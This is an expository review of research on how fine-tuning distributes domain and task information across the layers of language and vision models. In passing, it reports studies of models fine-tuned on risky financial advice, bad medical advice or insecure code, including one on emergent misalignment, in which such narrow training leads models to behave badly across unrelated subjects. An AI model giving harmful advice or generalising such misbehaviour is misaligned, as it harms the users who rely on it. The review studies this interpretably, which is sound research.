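Leaving out fine-tuning is one clean way to look for domain information. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Understanding Domain Learning in Language Models Through Subpopulation Analysis*, trained BERT-base from scratch to predict hidden words in Amazon product reviews. They trained one model on 50,000 reviews, 10,000 from each of five categories: books, clothing, electronics, home and kitchen, and films and television. Five control models were trained on a single category each. All six models had the same architecture and task, so the many-domain model differs from the books model only because of the other 40,000 reviews and the extra training steps that came with them.

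They ran held-out book reviews through the books model and the many-domain model and compared the two layer by layer. They measured similarity with SVCCA, which keeps enough of each representation's strongest directions to cover 99% of the variance, then averages the correlations that CCA finds between the two reduced representations. Because the books model was fine-tuned only on book reviews, they reason that if a layer of the many-domain model resembles its counterpart in the books model, that layer holds information specific to books.

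Throughout training, similarity was highest in the bottom layers and fell towards the top in almost perfect layer order. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the lower layers hold more domain-specific information than the upper ones. They also checked whether depth alone could produce this decline, since successive nonlinear steps lower the correlation even between untrained networks. Among ten models with random weights, the bottom layer's score exceeded the top layer's by 0.139 on average, while the gap between the trained models was 0.428, about three times as large.

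So depth alone doesn't explain the slope, but the slope's connection to domains is weaker than it looks. Both models also learn ordinary English from their reviews, and that shared knowledge raises the similarity score. The researchers broke the score down by type of word. They called a word domain-specific if it appeared in at least 20 reviews of one category and in no more than 10 reviews of all the others combined, and general if it appeared in at least 20 reviews of every category. General words occurred 7,696 times on average, compared with 75 times for words specific to books. The score for all words was almost identical to the score for general words alone, so the slope mostly reflects general words.

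For domain-specific words, similarity was high in the last layer as well, and with enough training data it rose as the model widened from a tenth of BERT-base's capacity to the full size. For general words, last-layer similarity fell as the model grew. Predictions for hidden words followed the same pattern. When the hidden word was "routers", in an electronics review, the full-size many-domain model and the electronics model both ranked a form of that word first, while at half capacity neither had it in its top five. When the hidden word was the general word "apart", in a book review, the many-domain and books models shared four of their top five predictions at half capacity and only one at full capacity.

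A large enough many-domain model thus seems to process specialised words much as a specialist model would, up to its last layer. Domain information would then sit in both the earliest and the latest layers, which differs from what the overall slope suggests.

The kind of domain matters here too. Amazon reviews all have the same form and purpose, and the categories differ mainly in vocabulary. The embedding layer mostly encodes word identity, so these differences are available there before any transformer layer runs. Zhao and colleagues did not test domains that share much of their vocabulary but differ in style, such as a review of a novel and an encyclopedia article about it. They did repeat the experiments on model size, data size and word type with how-to guides from WikiHow, and found broadly the same trends.

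### The same method applied to tasks

In *Layer by Layer*, the same group (Zhao, Ziser and Cohen, 2024) later applied the method to fine-tuned language models. They used LoRA to tune the 32-layer Llama 2 7B on more than 60 language datasets at once, with every example phrased as an instruction, and to tune more than 60 control copies on one task each. For each task, they used CKA to compare the control's representations of the last token of each instruction with those of the multi-task model and the untuned Llama 2.

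The untuned model closely resembled the controls in the early layers and progressively less in later ones, though the resemblance varied widely between tasks. It stayed close to the controls for sentiment, paraphrase detection and commonsense reasoning, but was much further from them for translation, summarisation and turning structured data into text. This suggests that next-word prediction had prepared the model less well for the latter tasks.

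The multi-task model had a different profile, which the researchers divide into three parts. In layers 1 to 9, the shared layers, it was less similar to many of the controls than the untuned model was. In layers 10 to 15, the transition layers, it came to closely resemble all of the controls. It stayed fairly close to them in layers 16 to 32, the refinement layers. Two other measurements support a change in the middle range. In two-dimensional projections, the tasks formed more distinct clusters between layers 10 and 15 than in the untuned model. Accounting for 99% of the variance in the multi-task model's representations also began to take more principal components.

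The evidence for the label "shared" is weaker. A low similarity score in layers 1 to 9 shows that the multi-task model differs from the specialists there, but not that the computations in those layers are general. The multi-task model trained for up to 100,000 steps, compared with at most 10,000 for a control, and on batches four times as large, so its early layers may simply have had more opportunity to change.

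The larger limitation for studying domains is that the controls differ in more than their tasks. The translation control uses different texts from the sentiment control, and it outputs sentences rather than a label. The boundaries at layers 10 and 16 therefore mark where the model begins to separate *datasets*, each of which combines a task, a domain and a format. Isolating the domain would require several controls with the same task, such as one that classifies sentiment in film reviews and another that does so in patients' comments.

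### Varying task and domain separately

Du, He and Feng (2026), in *What Should Federated LoRA Share?*, built an experiment that separates domain from task. They study federated learning, in which several parties, called clients, train on private data and exchange only parts of what they learn, and they wanted to know what the clients' fine-tuning has in common. They used GPT-2, a 12-layer OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, and set up eight clients, two for each combination of domain and task. The domains were films and products, and the tasks were identifying a sentence's sentiment and identifying its tense. Both tasks used the same template-generated sentences, with different instructions and labels. Both also required a choice between two answer words, so the output format hardly varied.

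Each client trained a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices $A$ and $B$ that add $BAh$ to a layer's output when the input is $h$. Comparing these matrices directly is unreliable. In a related experiment with RoBERTa, the clients' $A$ matrices matched perfectly when they had started from the same random values, and matched no better than chance when they had started from different ones. The researchers therefore compared what the adapters do to the inputs they actually receive:

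$$G = BA\,\Sigma^{1/2}, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[hh^{\top}]$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much a client's inputs vary in each direction, so $G$ gives less weight to parts of the adapter that act on directions in which those inputs vary little. The leading right singular vector of $G$ is the input direction in which the adapter has the most effect. The agreement between two clients is the squared cosine of the angle between their leading directions, which ranges from 0 to 1.

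Let $S_{dt}$ be the average agreement over pairs of clients, where $d$ is 1 if the two have the same domain and 0 if not, and $t$ does the same for the task. Then

$$C_{\text{task}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(S_{11} + S_{01} - S_{10} - S_{00})$$

$$C_{\text{domain}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(S_{11} + S_{10} - S_{01} - S_{00})$$

The task contrast is how much more two clients agree, on average, when they share a task than when they don't, weighting same-domain and different-domain pairs equally. The domain contrast is the equivalent measure for sharing a domain. Du and colleagues computed both for three groups of tokens, averaging over layers and five training runs.

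| Tokens | Task contrast, same start | Task contrast, separate starts | Domain contrast, same start | Domain contrast, separate starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.224 | 0.201 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| Sentence | 0.212 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.039 |
| Final token, where the answer comes next | 0.242 | 0.237 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

("Start" refers to the initial values of the adapters' $A$ matrices.)

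In every row, sharing a task mattered at least four times as much as sharing a domain. The domain contrast was small but reliably above zero, and it was largest on the sentence itself, which contains the words about films or products. Agreement between clients with different tasks was still about 0.65 to 0.67, so much of what the adapters did was common to all eight. The effect of the task was strongest in the later layers, both on the sentence and at the final token. At the final token, agreement in the early layers was high whatever the task.

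This agrees with the experiment by Kowsher and colleagues, in which the late layers changed with a new task but hardly at all with a new domain.

Each adapter could use four directions. The task contrast was larger than the domain contrast in the single strongest direction, but the order reversed when Du and colleagues compared all four on the sentence tokens, for adapters with the same starting values. The task contrast was then 0.190, and the domain contrast was about 0.25, calculated from the difference they report between the two. One reading is that the strongest direction reflects the task and the weaker ones reflect the domain.

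That reading may overstate the effect of fine-tuning. Clients that start from the same $A$ end with similar $A$ matrices, with overlaps of 0.82 to 0.94. Much of the remaining difference in their four directions could therefore come from $\Sigma$, which describes the inputs, and clients in the same domain received the same kind of sentences. When clients started from separate $A$ matrices, the task contrast remained larger than the domain contrast regardless of how many directions were kept.

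The sizes of these contrasts also depend on which domains and tasks are compared. Template sentences about films and products are similar domains, while judging sentiment and identifying tense are largely unrelated tasks. Medical notes and tweets might produce a much larger domain contrast. The measure also describes how adapters act on their inputs, not how much domain information the layer's representation contains.

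### One fine-tuned model, two kinds of text

Merchant and colleagues fed different text to each of their fine-tuned MNLI and SQuAD models, keeping the model's weights and task the same. They compared each model with the base model on held-out in-domain examples and on Wikipedia sentences.

Both models moved much further from the base model on in-domain text than on out-of-domain text, although the change was concentrated in the top layers in both cases. The result was about the same for training examples as for held-out ones, so the models had not merely memorised particular examples. The input format does not seem to be responsible either, since the trends were similar when the researchers fed in only the first sentence of each MNLI pair, or only the SQuAD questions.

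Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes BERT's representations for the fine-tuning domain, while on other domains the model behaves more like the base model. This weighs against the idea that new late layers override old knowledge on unfamiliar input, because representations of out-of-domain text changed less. It suggests the opposite failure, in which the model doesn't apply what it has learned to text from other domains. Merchant and colleagues take the result as a sign that fine-tuning could be made to generalise better.

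The experiment can't be used to distinguish between these failures because it involved no out-of-domain errors. Ordinary Wikipedia sentences have no MNLI labels, so the model couldn't misclassify them. BERT was also pretrained on Wikipedia, so a model might treat less familiar text, such as patients' comments, quite differently.

### Traces of the training data in unrelated text

A study of newer models seems at first to contradict this one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on very narrow data. Some were trained on synthetic documents that assert a few false facts, for instance about baking cakes, and others on risky financial advice or bad medical advice.

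The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through each model and through the version from before the narrow training. They took the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens, subtracted one model's from the other's, and averaged over the samples. For token position $j$ this gives

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\right)$$

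Averaging cancels whatever is particular to a given text. What remains is a constant push that fine-tuning has added to everything the model reads.

To interpret this vector, they inserted it into an unrelated prompt and looked at which tokens the model then gave high probability. Depending on the model and the type of training, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens at the most informative position were relevant to the fine-tuning data. The cake model produced "Culinary". They also added a scaled-up copy of the vector at every token while the model generated text. With this addition, the model trained on financial advice responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by recommending high-growth stocks.

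In a further test, an AI agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what the fine-tuning had been about, using these readings and up to five prompts to the models. It identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent without the readings did so for 39%, even though it could use 50 prompts.

The middle layer of these models therefore carried information about a narrow training set even when the models were processing unrelated text. Minder and colleagues looked only at that layer, so their result doesn't show which layer has the strongest trace of the training set.

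In one of the 33 models, the trace was closer to the disposition the model had learned than to the domain of its training data. That model had trained only on sequences of numbers, taken from another experiment in which such sequences give a model a preference for cats. On web text, its ten most likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", whereas numbers would be expected if the vector recorded the kind of input the model had received. For the cake and finance models, the domain and the learned disposition coincide, so their traces can't show which is responsible.

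One experiment by Minder and colleagues bears directly on harm outside the training domain. In three fine-tuned models, they replaced the activation's component along $\bar{\delta}$ with its value from before fine-tuning. All three models then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well, so the fine-tuned component had been helping there. On ordinary web text, the Qwen and Llama models predicted slightly better after the replacement. The Gemma model did slightly worse, but no more so than when the researchers replaced the component along a comparable direction unrelated to the fine-tuning.

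In two of the three models, then, part of what fine-tuning added improved performance in-domain but worsened it elsewhere. This is close to what the override hypothesis predicts, except that the change was at the middle layer rather than in the late layers. Performance was also measured by next-word prediction on general text, which is far from showing that a model had lost a specific task it could previously do.

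### Why one study finds little change and the other a clear trace

The two findings are more compatible than they sound. Merchant and colleagues found some change on Wikipedia text, though less than on in-domain text. Minder and colleagues found that the change on unrelated text is readable, but even a small change could be readable. Still, the studies differ in several respects, any of which might explain the different impressions.

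CKA and RSA can miss a change that shifts every input's representation by the same vector. CKA subtracts the mean, so such a shift leaves it at exactly 1. RSA with cosines, which Merchant and colleagues used, responds only weakly if the shift is small. For example, moving the four points from earlier, (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), by 0.1 along the first axis lowers RSA only to 0.985. Minder and colleagues set out to measure this kind of constant shift. A fine-tuned model could therefore score as nearly unchanged on unrelated text and still carry a trace that an agent can read.

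Token position probably contributes as well. Merchant and colleagues sampled tokens at random, so most came from well inside a text, while Minder and colleagues based their main results on the first five tokens. When they extended their analysis to the first 128 positions, the later ones generally carried less information, though still some.

The evidence is strongest for the breadth of the training data, because Minder and colleagues varied it while keeping the models and the method the same. They took 40,000 documents about a set of false facts and mixed in ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 unrelated samples weakened the trace considerably. When the mixture was half web text, no agent's grades averaged above 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 1 means that it had identified nothing correctly. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, and markedly so for Llama 3.2 1B. Minder and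 colleagues explain the trace as overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by representing "cakes" all the time, and nothing in the data penalises this.

MNLI and SQuAD are much broader. SQuAD's passages cover many subjects, and Zhao and colleagues, in their study of product reviews, cite it as a dataset that researchers treat as one domain although it contains several. On the overfitting account, tuning on SQuAD should leave little trace on unrelated text, because the model has no single subject to represent constantly. Minder and colleagues also found minimal or undetectable traces after broad chat training. Models adapted to a domain with more realistic and varied data fell in between.

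The remaining possible explanation is the difference between the models. BERT-base has 110 million parameters and processes a whole passage at once, while the 33 newer models are at least nine times as large and process text from left to right. The trace appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, so a quirk of one family is unlikely to explain it. But ruling out the type of model would require fine-tuning a BERT on 40,000 documents about cakes and looking for the same trace, or running the RSA comparison on one of the newer models.

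A third study suggests that the change affects other text to varying degrees. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that behave badly across many subjects after training on bad answers in one narrow area. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models with LoRA on risky financial advice or insecure code. They then recorded how fine-tuning had shifted the activations for the training prompts and, separately, for evaluation prompts on other subjects, excluding the answers in both cases.

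To test whether the shifts pointed the same way, they extracted the main directions of the training-prompt shifts and tried to rebuild each evaluation-prompt shift from them. With 128 directions, the rebuilt and actual shifts at the last prompt token had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. Part of that similarity may come from the average training shift alone, which the method adds back in before the comparison. That average still matters here because it is the same kind of constant push that Minder and colleagues found.

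Evaluation prompts that had more closely resembled the training prompts before fine-tuning had more similar shifts. At layer 32, halfway up the stack, this resemblance accounted for 84% of the variation in how well the shifts could be reconstructed, compared with about 3% for resemblance to randomly chosen directions. At layer 64, the last, resemblance to the training prompts accounted for only 26%, and the shifts were also less alike overall.

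This offers a way to reconcile the other two results. Fine-tuning shifts the model's representations of in-domain text most, and shifts those of other text according to how similar they already were to the in-domain ones. The common part of the shift is larger in the middle layers, where Minder and colleagues looked. The shift depends more on the particular prompt in the top layers, where Merchant and colleagues found the large gap between in-domain text and Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that without sufficiently varied training examples, a model can't learn when not to apply what it has learned. Their evidence comes from a single model family and from training on harmful or insecure answers, so it may not carry over to tasks like sentiment analysis or question answering.

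### Depth in images and text

In the review experiment, domain information appeared in the lowest layers of BERT and, for specialised words, in the highest layers as well. In image models, sensitivity to the domain seems to increase towards the last layers. The best comparison comes from CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. It classifies an image by finding the caption whose vector is closest to the image's.

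Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming Lost Text Layers for Source-Free Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, fed CLIP's image encoder pictures from ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, paintings and other renditions of everyday categories. They measured how similar each layer's output was for the same category in different styles. The similarity fell from close to 1 in the first layers to about 0.77 by the end. For the text encoder, they used captions naming both a category and a style, such as a dog as a cartoon or as a painting. The similarity between text outputs dipped in the early layers and then recovered, staying above 0.9.

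They attribute the difference to what the last layers attend to. In the text encoder, the token that summarises the caption gives over 60% of its attention to the category word by the final layers, so "dog" outweighs "cartoon". In the image encoder, about 60% of the attention ends up on a small group of image patches, many of them in the background, where style can vary widely between pictures of the same thing.

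The text vectors are likely to be more alike than the image vectors anyway, though, because the two captions differ by only a word or two and both contain "dog", while a photograph and a painting of a dog may have hardly a pixel in common. The high similarity of the images in early layers also needs a baseline, which should be the similarity between different categories in the same style at each layer. If the measurements use the image encoder's summary token, as other parts of the study do, similarity would be close to 1 in the first layers even for a dog and an aeroplane, because that token starts out identical for every picture and only gradually collects information.

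A second experiment avoids these problems by measuring accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used Office-Home, which has pictures of the same categories in four visual domains, and tuned the image and text encoders separately on each domain. They then combined features from encoders tuned on different domains and tested how well each combination classified. Swapping the text features made little difference to accuracy, while swapping the image features changed it a lot. This suggests that what the text encoder learned in one domain was largely usable in another, much more than what the image encoder learned.

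The domain of the pictures also affected which layers of the *text* encoder were useful. CLIP did best with its full text encoder on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but on ImageNet-R, with the same 200 categories, it did better with the seventh text layer removed. Such layers still held useful information, however. In tests on crop diseases, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays, removing the best-chosen text layer for each dataset gave an average accuracy of 56.3%, but keeping that layer and giving its output extra weight gave 56.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 55.9%. Removing the wrong layer lowered the average to 50.7%, so the small gains depend on knowing in advance which layer to pick.

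Domain information can remain even when similarity across domains is high, though some researchers expect single-domain training to remove it. Two text vectors with a similarity of 0.9 can still differ along one weak direction that encodes "cartoon" or "painting", and a linear probe could find it. The image result shows that style takes up a growing share of the representation, while the text result shows that its share is small.

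The disagreement over depth may also come partly from which vector the researchers recorded. The review experiment used the vectors of individual words, and a word like "router" identifies its domain in the embedding layer. A summary token gets the same information from the rest of the input, so the domain can only appear in it later. A fairer test would train probes for the domain on both kinds of vector, at every layer of the same model, before and after fine-tuning.

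## The view that late layers compress away what other domains need

Late layers that add almost nothing on the fine-tuning task could still hurt performance on other data. Phang and colleagues removed the top four layers of a tuned review classifier with little loss in performance, but they tested the shortened model on more reviews of the same kind. According to the *tunnel effect hypothesis*, layers like these make a network worse on other data. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Tunnel Effect* that sufficiently large networks split into two parts as they train. The early layers, the extractor, build representations in which a linear classifier can already separate the training classes. The remaining layers, the tunnel, compress these representations, "hindering the model's out-of-distribution generalization".

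If this view is right, the middle layers hold information that other domains need, and the late layers discard it. Retraining the output head could not recover that information, but a classifier attached to a middle layer could still use it. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers attached this way.

### How training could discard useful distinctions

A classifier keeps learning after it gets every training example right. With two classes, the usual loss on one example is

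$$L = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

where $m$ is the margin, the amount by which the right class outscores the wrong one. Raising the margin from 2 to 4 cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.018, so training goes on pushing the classes apart. The push is strongest on examples with small margins, which brings stragglers closer to the rest of their class. Differences within a class that don't affect the margin do nothing to lower the loss, and the penalty on large weights that many training recipes include favours losing them.

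Taken to its limit, this process moves every example of a class to the class's mean, a state known as *neural collapse*. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work that found neural collapse in the final layers of networks and, more weakly, in intermediate layers. With $k$ classes, complete collapse leaves only $k$ distinct points, which span at most $k-1$ directions after centring. It would therefore reduce the 768 dimensions of a two-class BERT-base model to one.

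Suppose a hospital wants to find comments about patient safety using the representations of a model fine-tuned to classify sentiment. "The waiting room was dirty" and "They gave my father the wrong dose" are both negative, so they share a training label, but only the second is about safety. Say that at layer 8 the first coordinate encodes sentiment and the second encodes whether the comment is about safety. The two complaints are then at (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). A favourable comment about the food is at (1, −1), and one about a nurse who caught a dangerous error is at (1, 1).

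Suppose the late layers multiply the second coordinate by $s$. The model classifies sentiment equally well for any value of $s$. At $s = 0$, both complaints are at (−1, 0), and no classifier that reads the last layer can tell them apart. At $s = 0.05$, a classifier can still separate them in principle, but if irrelevant variation of about 0.1 remains along the same axis, the two kinds of comment will overlap and the classifier will make many errors. A classifier attached to layer 8 could separate them without this problem.

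Masarczyk and colleagues measure compression by *numerical rank*, the number of directions whose variance is more than a thousandth of the largest. In the hospital example, the safety direction is no longer counted once $s$ falls below about 0.03, although the complaints are still distinct. A fall in rank therefore shows that distinctions have weakened, but they may still be present.

### What probes find at each depth

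Masarczyk and colleagues trained three kinds of image classifier from scratch: a fully connected network, the convolutional network VGG-19, and ResNet-34, a convolutional network whose blocks add their output to a running sum, much as transformer layers do. The training images were 32-by-32-pixel photographs from datasets with 10 or 100 classes. The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to recognise the training classes, and placed the start of the tunnel where the probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy.

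On the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, that happened at layer 4 of 13 in the fully connected network, layer 7 of 19 in VGG-19 and layer 20 of 34 in ResNet-34. The probes improved little after that point, while the numerical rank fell to roughly the number of classes, apart from a temporary spike in the ResNet. In VGG-19, images of the same class drew closer together and the class centres moved apart, as neural collapse predicts. The tunnel layers of the fully connected network had high CKA with one another, similar to the block of similar late layers that Phang and colleagues found in tuned RoBERTa models.

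To test generalisation, the researchers froze the networks and trained new probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100, a dataset with different categories. In most experiments, accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then declined along with the rank. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels, and their accuracy on the new classes began to fall at an earlier layer. Making the fully connected network deeper lengthened only the tunnel, and the extractor still ended at about layer 4.

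This experiment changes the task more than the domain. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both contain small photographs of everyday subjects, and the probes had to sort them into new categories. The decline therefore supports the idea that late layers lose distinctions the training labels did not require, but it does not show how a network handles its old task on an unfamiliar kind of input.

The timing of the compression also fits the mechanism poorly. If training compresses classes after separating them, rank should fall late in training, but in VGG-19 the rank of the deeper layers collapsed within the first 75 steps and stayed low. Masarczyk and colleagues say the connection between low rank and the formation of separable classes is not yet understood.

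### The same task on different images

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, kept the task the same and changed the images. They froze publicly available networks and trained a linear classifier on each layer. They then compared the best of the earlier layers with the last representation before the output head. They trained the classifiers on examples of the shifted data in one set of experiments, and only on the network's original training data in another, which they call zero-shot.

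The largest zero-shot gains came on datasets where a misleading cue usually accompanies the label. In Waterbirds, for example, most training pictures show waterbirds over water and land birds over land. The researchers scored each model by its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, such as waterbirds over land. With ResNets, using the best earlier layer instead of the last representation raised this score from 79.4% to 87.1% on Waterbirds and from 56.0% to 82.0% on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. On a version of CelebA with several misleading cues, the score rose from 20.8% to 46.0%.

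The Waterbirds scores by layer suggest that not all of this gain reflects lost information. Classifiers trained with shifted examples scored 93.9% on the last representation and 94.0% on the layer before it. Classifiers trained without them scored 79.4% and 86.7%. The last representation still held nearly everything needed to recognise a waterbird over land, but a classifier trained on ordinary pictures did not use it well. This fits better with the view that knowledge survives but other signals outweigh it.

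On some other datasets, the last layer's representation remained worse than an earlier one even with plenty of shifted examples. A linear classifier on the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat one on the last layer by 16.8 points on handwritten digits with misleading colours, and by 6.3 points on noisy or blurred CIFAR-10 pictures.

The gaps were much smaller in vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them as tokens. With shifted examples available, the best earlier layer gained 1.1 points on the coloured digits and 1.3 on corrupted CIFAR-10, but lost 0.2 on corrupted CIFAR-100. If tuned language models behave more like vision transformers than ResNets, compression may explain only a small part of their failures.

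In the zero-shot results, the classifiers never trained on shifted images, but Uselis and Oh used labelled shifted images to choose the best layer. The best layer varied between datasets, so a developer who doesn't know what domain a model will be used in could not choose it this way.

Uselis and Oh suggest that intermediate layers do better because they respond less to the shift. For each group of images they compute

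$$\text{sensitivity} = \left|\,1 - \frac{D(\text{train},\text{test})}{D(\text{train},\text{train})}\,\right|$$

where $D$ is the average squared distance between pairs of representations. A score of 0 means that test images are as far from training images as training images are from one another. For rare groups, such as blond men in CelebA, sensitivity was higher at the last representation than in the intermediate layers.

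Neural collapse alone could produce this pattern. Suppose the average squared distance is 4 between training images and 5 between training and test images, which gives a sensitivity of 0.25. If later layers compress those distances to 1 and 3, sensitivity rises to 2, even though the test images are now closer to the training images. The training classes have become tight clusters, and the unfamiliar test images lie well outside them.

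Odonnat and colleagues varied the size of the shift. For 15 vision transformers of 22 million to 7 billion parameters, they trained classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, using outputs from eight points inside each layer. They then tested the classifiers on pictures with noise, blur, snow or altered contrast at three levels of severity. Averaged over the models, the best depth moved earlier as the corruption became more severe, and its advantage over the last layer grew. The shift is the likely cause, since the categories and the training pictures stayed the same.

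These models were pretrained but not fine-tuned on a particular domain. In a smaller experiment, Odonnat and colleagues fine-tuned an 86-million-parameter vision transformer separately on four image sets and probed it on each set before and after. Before fine-tuning, middle layers gave the highest accuracy on the images least like the pretraining data, such as pictures with heavy speckle noise. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily up to the last layer on all four sets.

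Fine-tuning can make a transformer's late layers the best ones for unfamiliar data, so they are not inherently bad at it. This experiment did not test whether they become worse for everything else, which is the question that matters here. One could test this by probing every layer with photographs of flowers, before and after tuning the model on speckled pictures.

### Which networks have a tunnel

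In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how general the tunnel effect is. They trained 64 image networks, varying the architecture, depth, image resolution, number of classes and use of data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images). They used 8,604 linear probes to measure how well each layer supported classification on the training data and on eight other datasets.

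They objected to locating the tunnel by accuracy on the training classes. In one VGG-type network, that accuracy reached 95% of its final value only at layer 14, but accuracy on other datasets had been falling since layer 9. Their main measure is instead the share of the best out-of-distribution accuracy that survives to the last representation:

$$r = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy at the last representation}}{\text{accuracy at the best layer}}$$

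A network that classifies a new dataset with 60% accuracy at its best layer and 45% at the end retains 75% of its best accuracy. Harun and colleagues count retention below 80% as a strong tunnel and retention of at least 95% as no tunnel. Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80% on average over the eight datasets, 13 retained between 80% and 90%, 8 between 90% and 95%, and 4 at least 95%.

The number of training classes had the largest effect on this measure. Dividing a fixed set of 10,000 training images among more classes greatly weakened the tunnel, whereas adding images per class had much less effect. Augmentation raised the share retained from 64% to 78%. Increasing the depth of a VGG-type network from 11 to 17 layers lowered the share from 89% to 69%. Whether the network was convolutional or a transformer mattered least of all the variables analysed.

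Harun and colleagues also probed eight widely used models pretrained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50 models had weak ones. They therefore revised the hypothesis, proposing that the extractor gets longer as the training inputs become more diverse. With enough diversity, it takes up the whole network and no tunnel forms.

The revision makes the hypothesis more relevant to fine-tuning. Pretraining data are usually very diverse, while a fine-tuning set may cover one domain with two or three labels, so fine-tuning might create a tunnel in a model that did not have one. Harun and colleagues did not test this, since they trained each of their 64 networks on a single dataset and did not fine-tune the ImageNet models.

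The two studies also disagree about whether the tunnel holds anything specific to a task. Each trained a network on one set of classes and then on another, saved the early and late layers after each stage, and tested different combinations of them. Masarczyk and colleagues used VGG-19 and two sets of five CIFAR-10 classes, while Harun and colleagues used ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes. The table gives accuracy on the first set of classes. Harun and colleagues tried two image sizes, and the table uses their results for the larger one.

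| Early layers from | Late layers from | Masarczyk and colleagues | Harun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | First stage | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| First stage | Second stage | 92.5% | 54.3% |
| Second stage | First stage | 50.7% | 21.6% |
| Second stage | Second stage | 50.8% | 20.4% |
| Second stage | First stage, then retraining for the first classes | 56.1% | 57.2% |
| Second stage | None, then retraining for the first classes | 74.4% | 52.5% |

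In the VGG-19 experiment, new late layers worked as well as the old ones. The network had forgotten the first classes because its early layers had changed, and retraining recovered much less accuracy with the old late layers in place than with no late layers. In the ResNet-18 experiment, the late layers were specific to the task and useful for it. Replacing only those layers lowered accuracy by 20 points, and keeping the old ones helped recovery.

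In both experiments, putting the old late layers back on top of the new early ones restored almost nothing, so neither result fits the simple view that new late layers override intact earlier knowledge. However, these networks learned from scratch and changed substantially at every depth. The lower layers of a fine-tuned transformer usually stay close to the base model's, so the same swap might work much better there.

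### Language models that no one has tuned to a domain

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Pretraining a language model to predict the next token is also a classification problem, but with one class for every token in the vocabulary. Llama 3 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and represents each token in 4,096 dimensions, so even complete neural collapse onto one point per next token need not reduce the rank of its representations. Fine-tuning a language model to choose between two labels is much closer to the image experiments.

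Even so, the late layers of pretrained language models are often not the best for other uses. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer: Uncovering Hidden Representations in Language Models*, tested vectors from every layer of several models on 32 tasks that involved classifying, clustering and reranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle.

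Skean and colleagues found this in general-purpose models such as Pythia, which were not fine-tuned for a particular domain, so domain fine-tuning can't be the whole reason late layers serve other purposes badly. They suggest that the last layer can become too specialised to its pretraining objective. A model trained to predict the next word needs a final vector that identifies that word, and the best vector for this may not be a good summary of the text.

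A study that finds that a tuned model's middle layers outperform its last layer in a new domain should therefore make the same comparison in the base model. If the middle layers lead by 5 points in the base model and 6 in the tuned model, fine-tuning accounts for only one point of the 6-point lead.

Their measurements of compression also look quite different from a tunnel. For the tokens of one prompt, they compute

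$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the representations' total squared length that lies along the $i$-th independent direction. Two equally strong directions give 0.69, while a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06, so low values mean strong compression. In Pythia, the value dipped in the middle layers, close to where performance on the text tasks was best. In the image classifiers of Masarczyk and colleagues, compression was strongest near the output, where performance on new classes was worst.

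The contrast is smaller than it seems because the two studies measured different things. Skean and colleagues measured how much tokens vary within one prompt, whereas the numerical rank is computed across separate inputs. A layer could make the representations of the words in a film review more alike by adding the review's overall meaning to each, while keeping different reviews distinct. That could help other tasks. Compression is more likely to harm a task when it merges inputs that the task needs to distinguish.

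Skean and colleagues attribute the mid-depth pattern to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each piece of its input from the preceding ones. Accuracy on ImageNet rose all the way to the last layer in four vision transformers with other training objectives, but it peaked in the middle layers of AIM, which predicts image patches in order. But the objective may not be the only factor. Odonnat and colleagues found that intermediate layers could beat the last one in two of the same four families, ViT and DINOv2, on data unlike their pretraining images. ImageNet is an easy test for ViT because ViT was pretrained on a larger version of it.

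Using the last layer appears to sacrifice less accuracy in newer language models. Odonnat and colleagues probed nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models on 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages. Probes worked best at 50% to 70% of the model's depth. But reading the residual stream at 60% depth instead of at the end raised accuracy by only about half a point on average, and it lowered accuracy by 1.1 points for the smallest Llama model.

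Using the vector at the same depth just after the layer's second normalisation step improved results by an average of 2.4 points over the last layer. Normalisation rescales a vector without adding information. The probes had only 8 to 16 examples per label, so they would benefit from a representation that is easier to learn from. Some of the last layer's apparent weakness may therefore come from how its information is arranged rather than from missing information.

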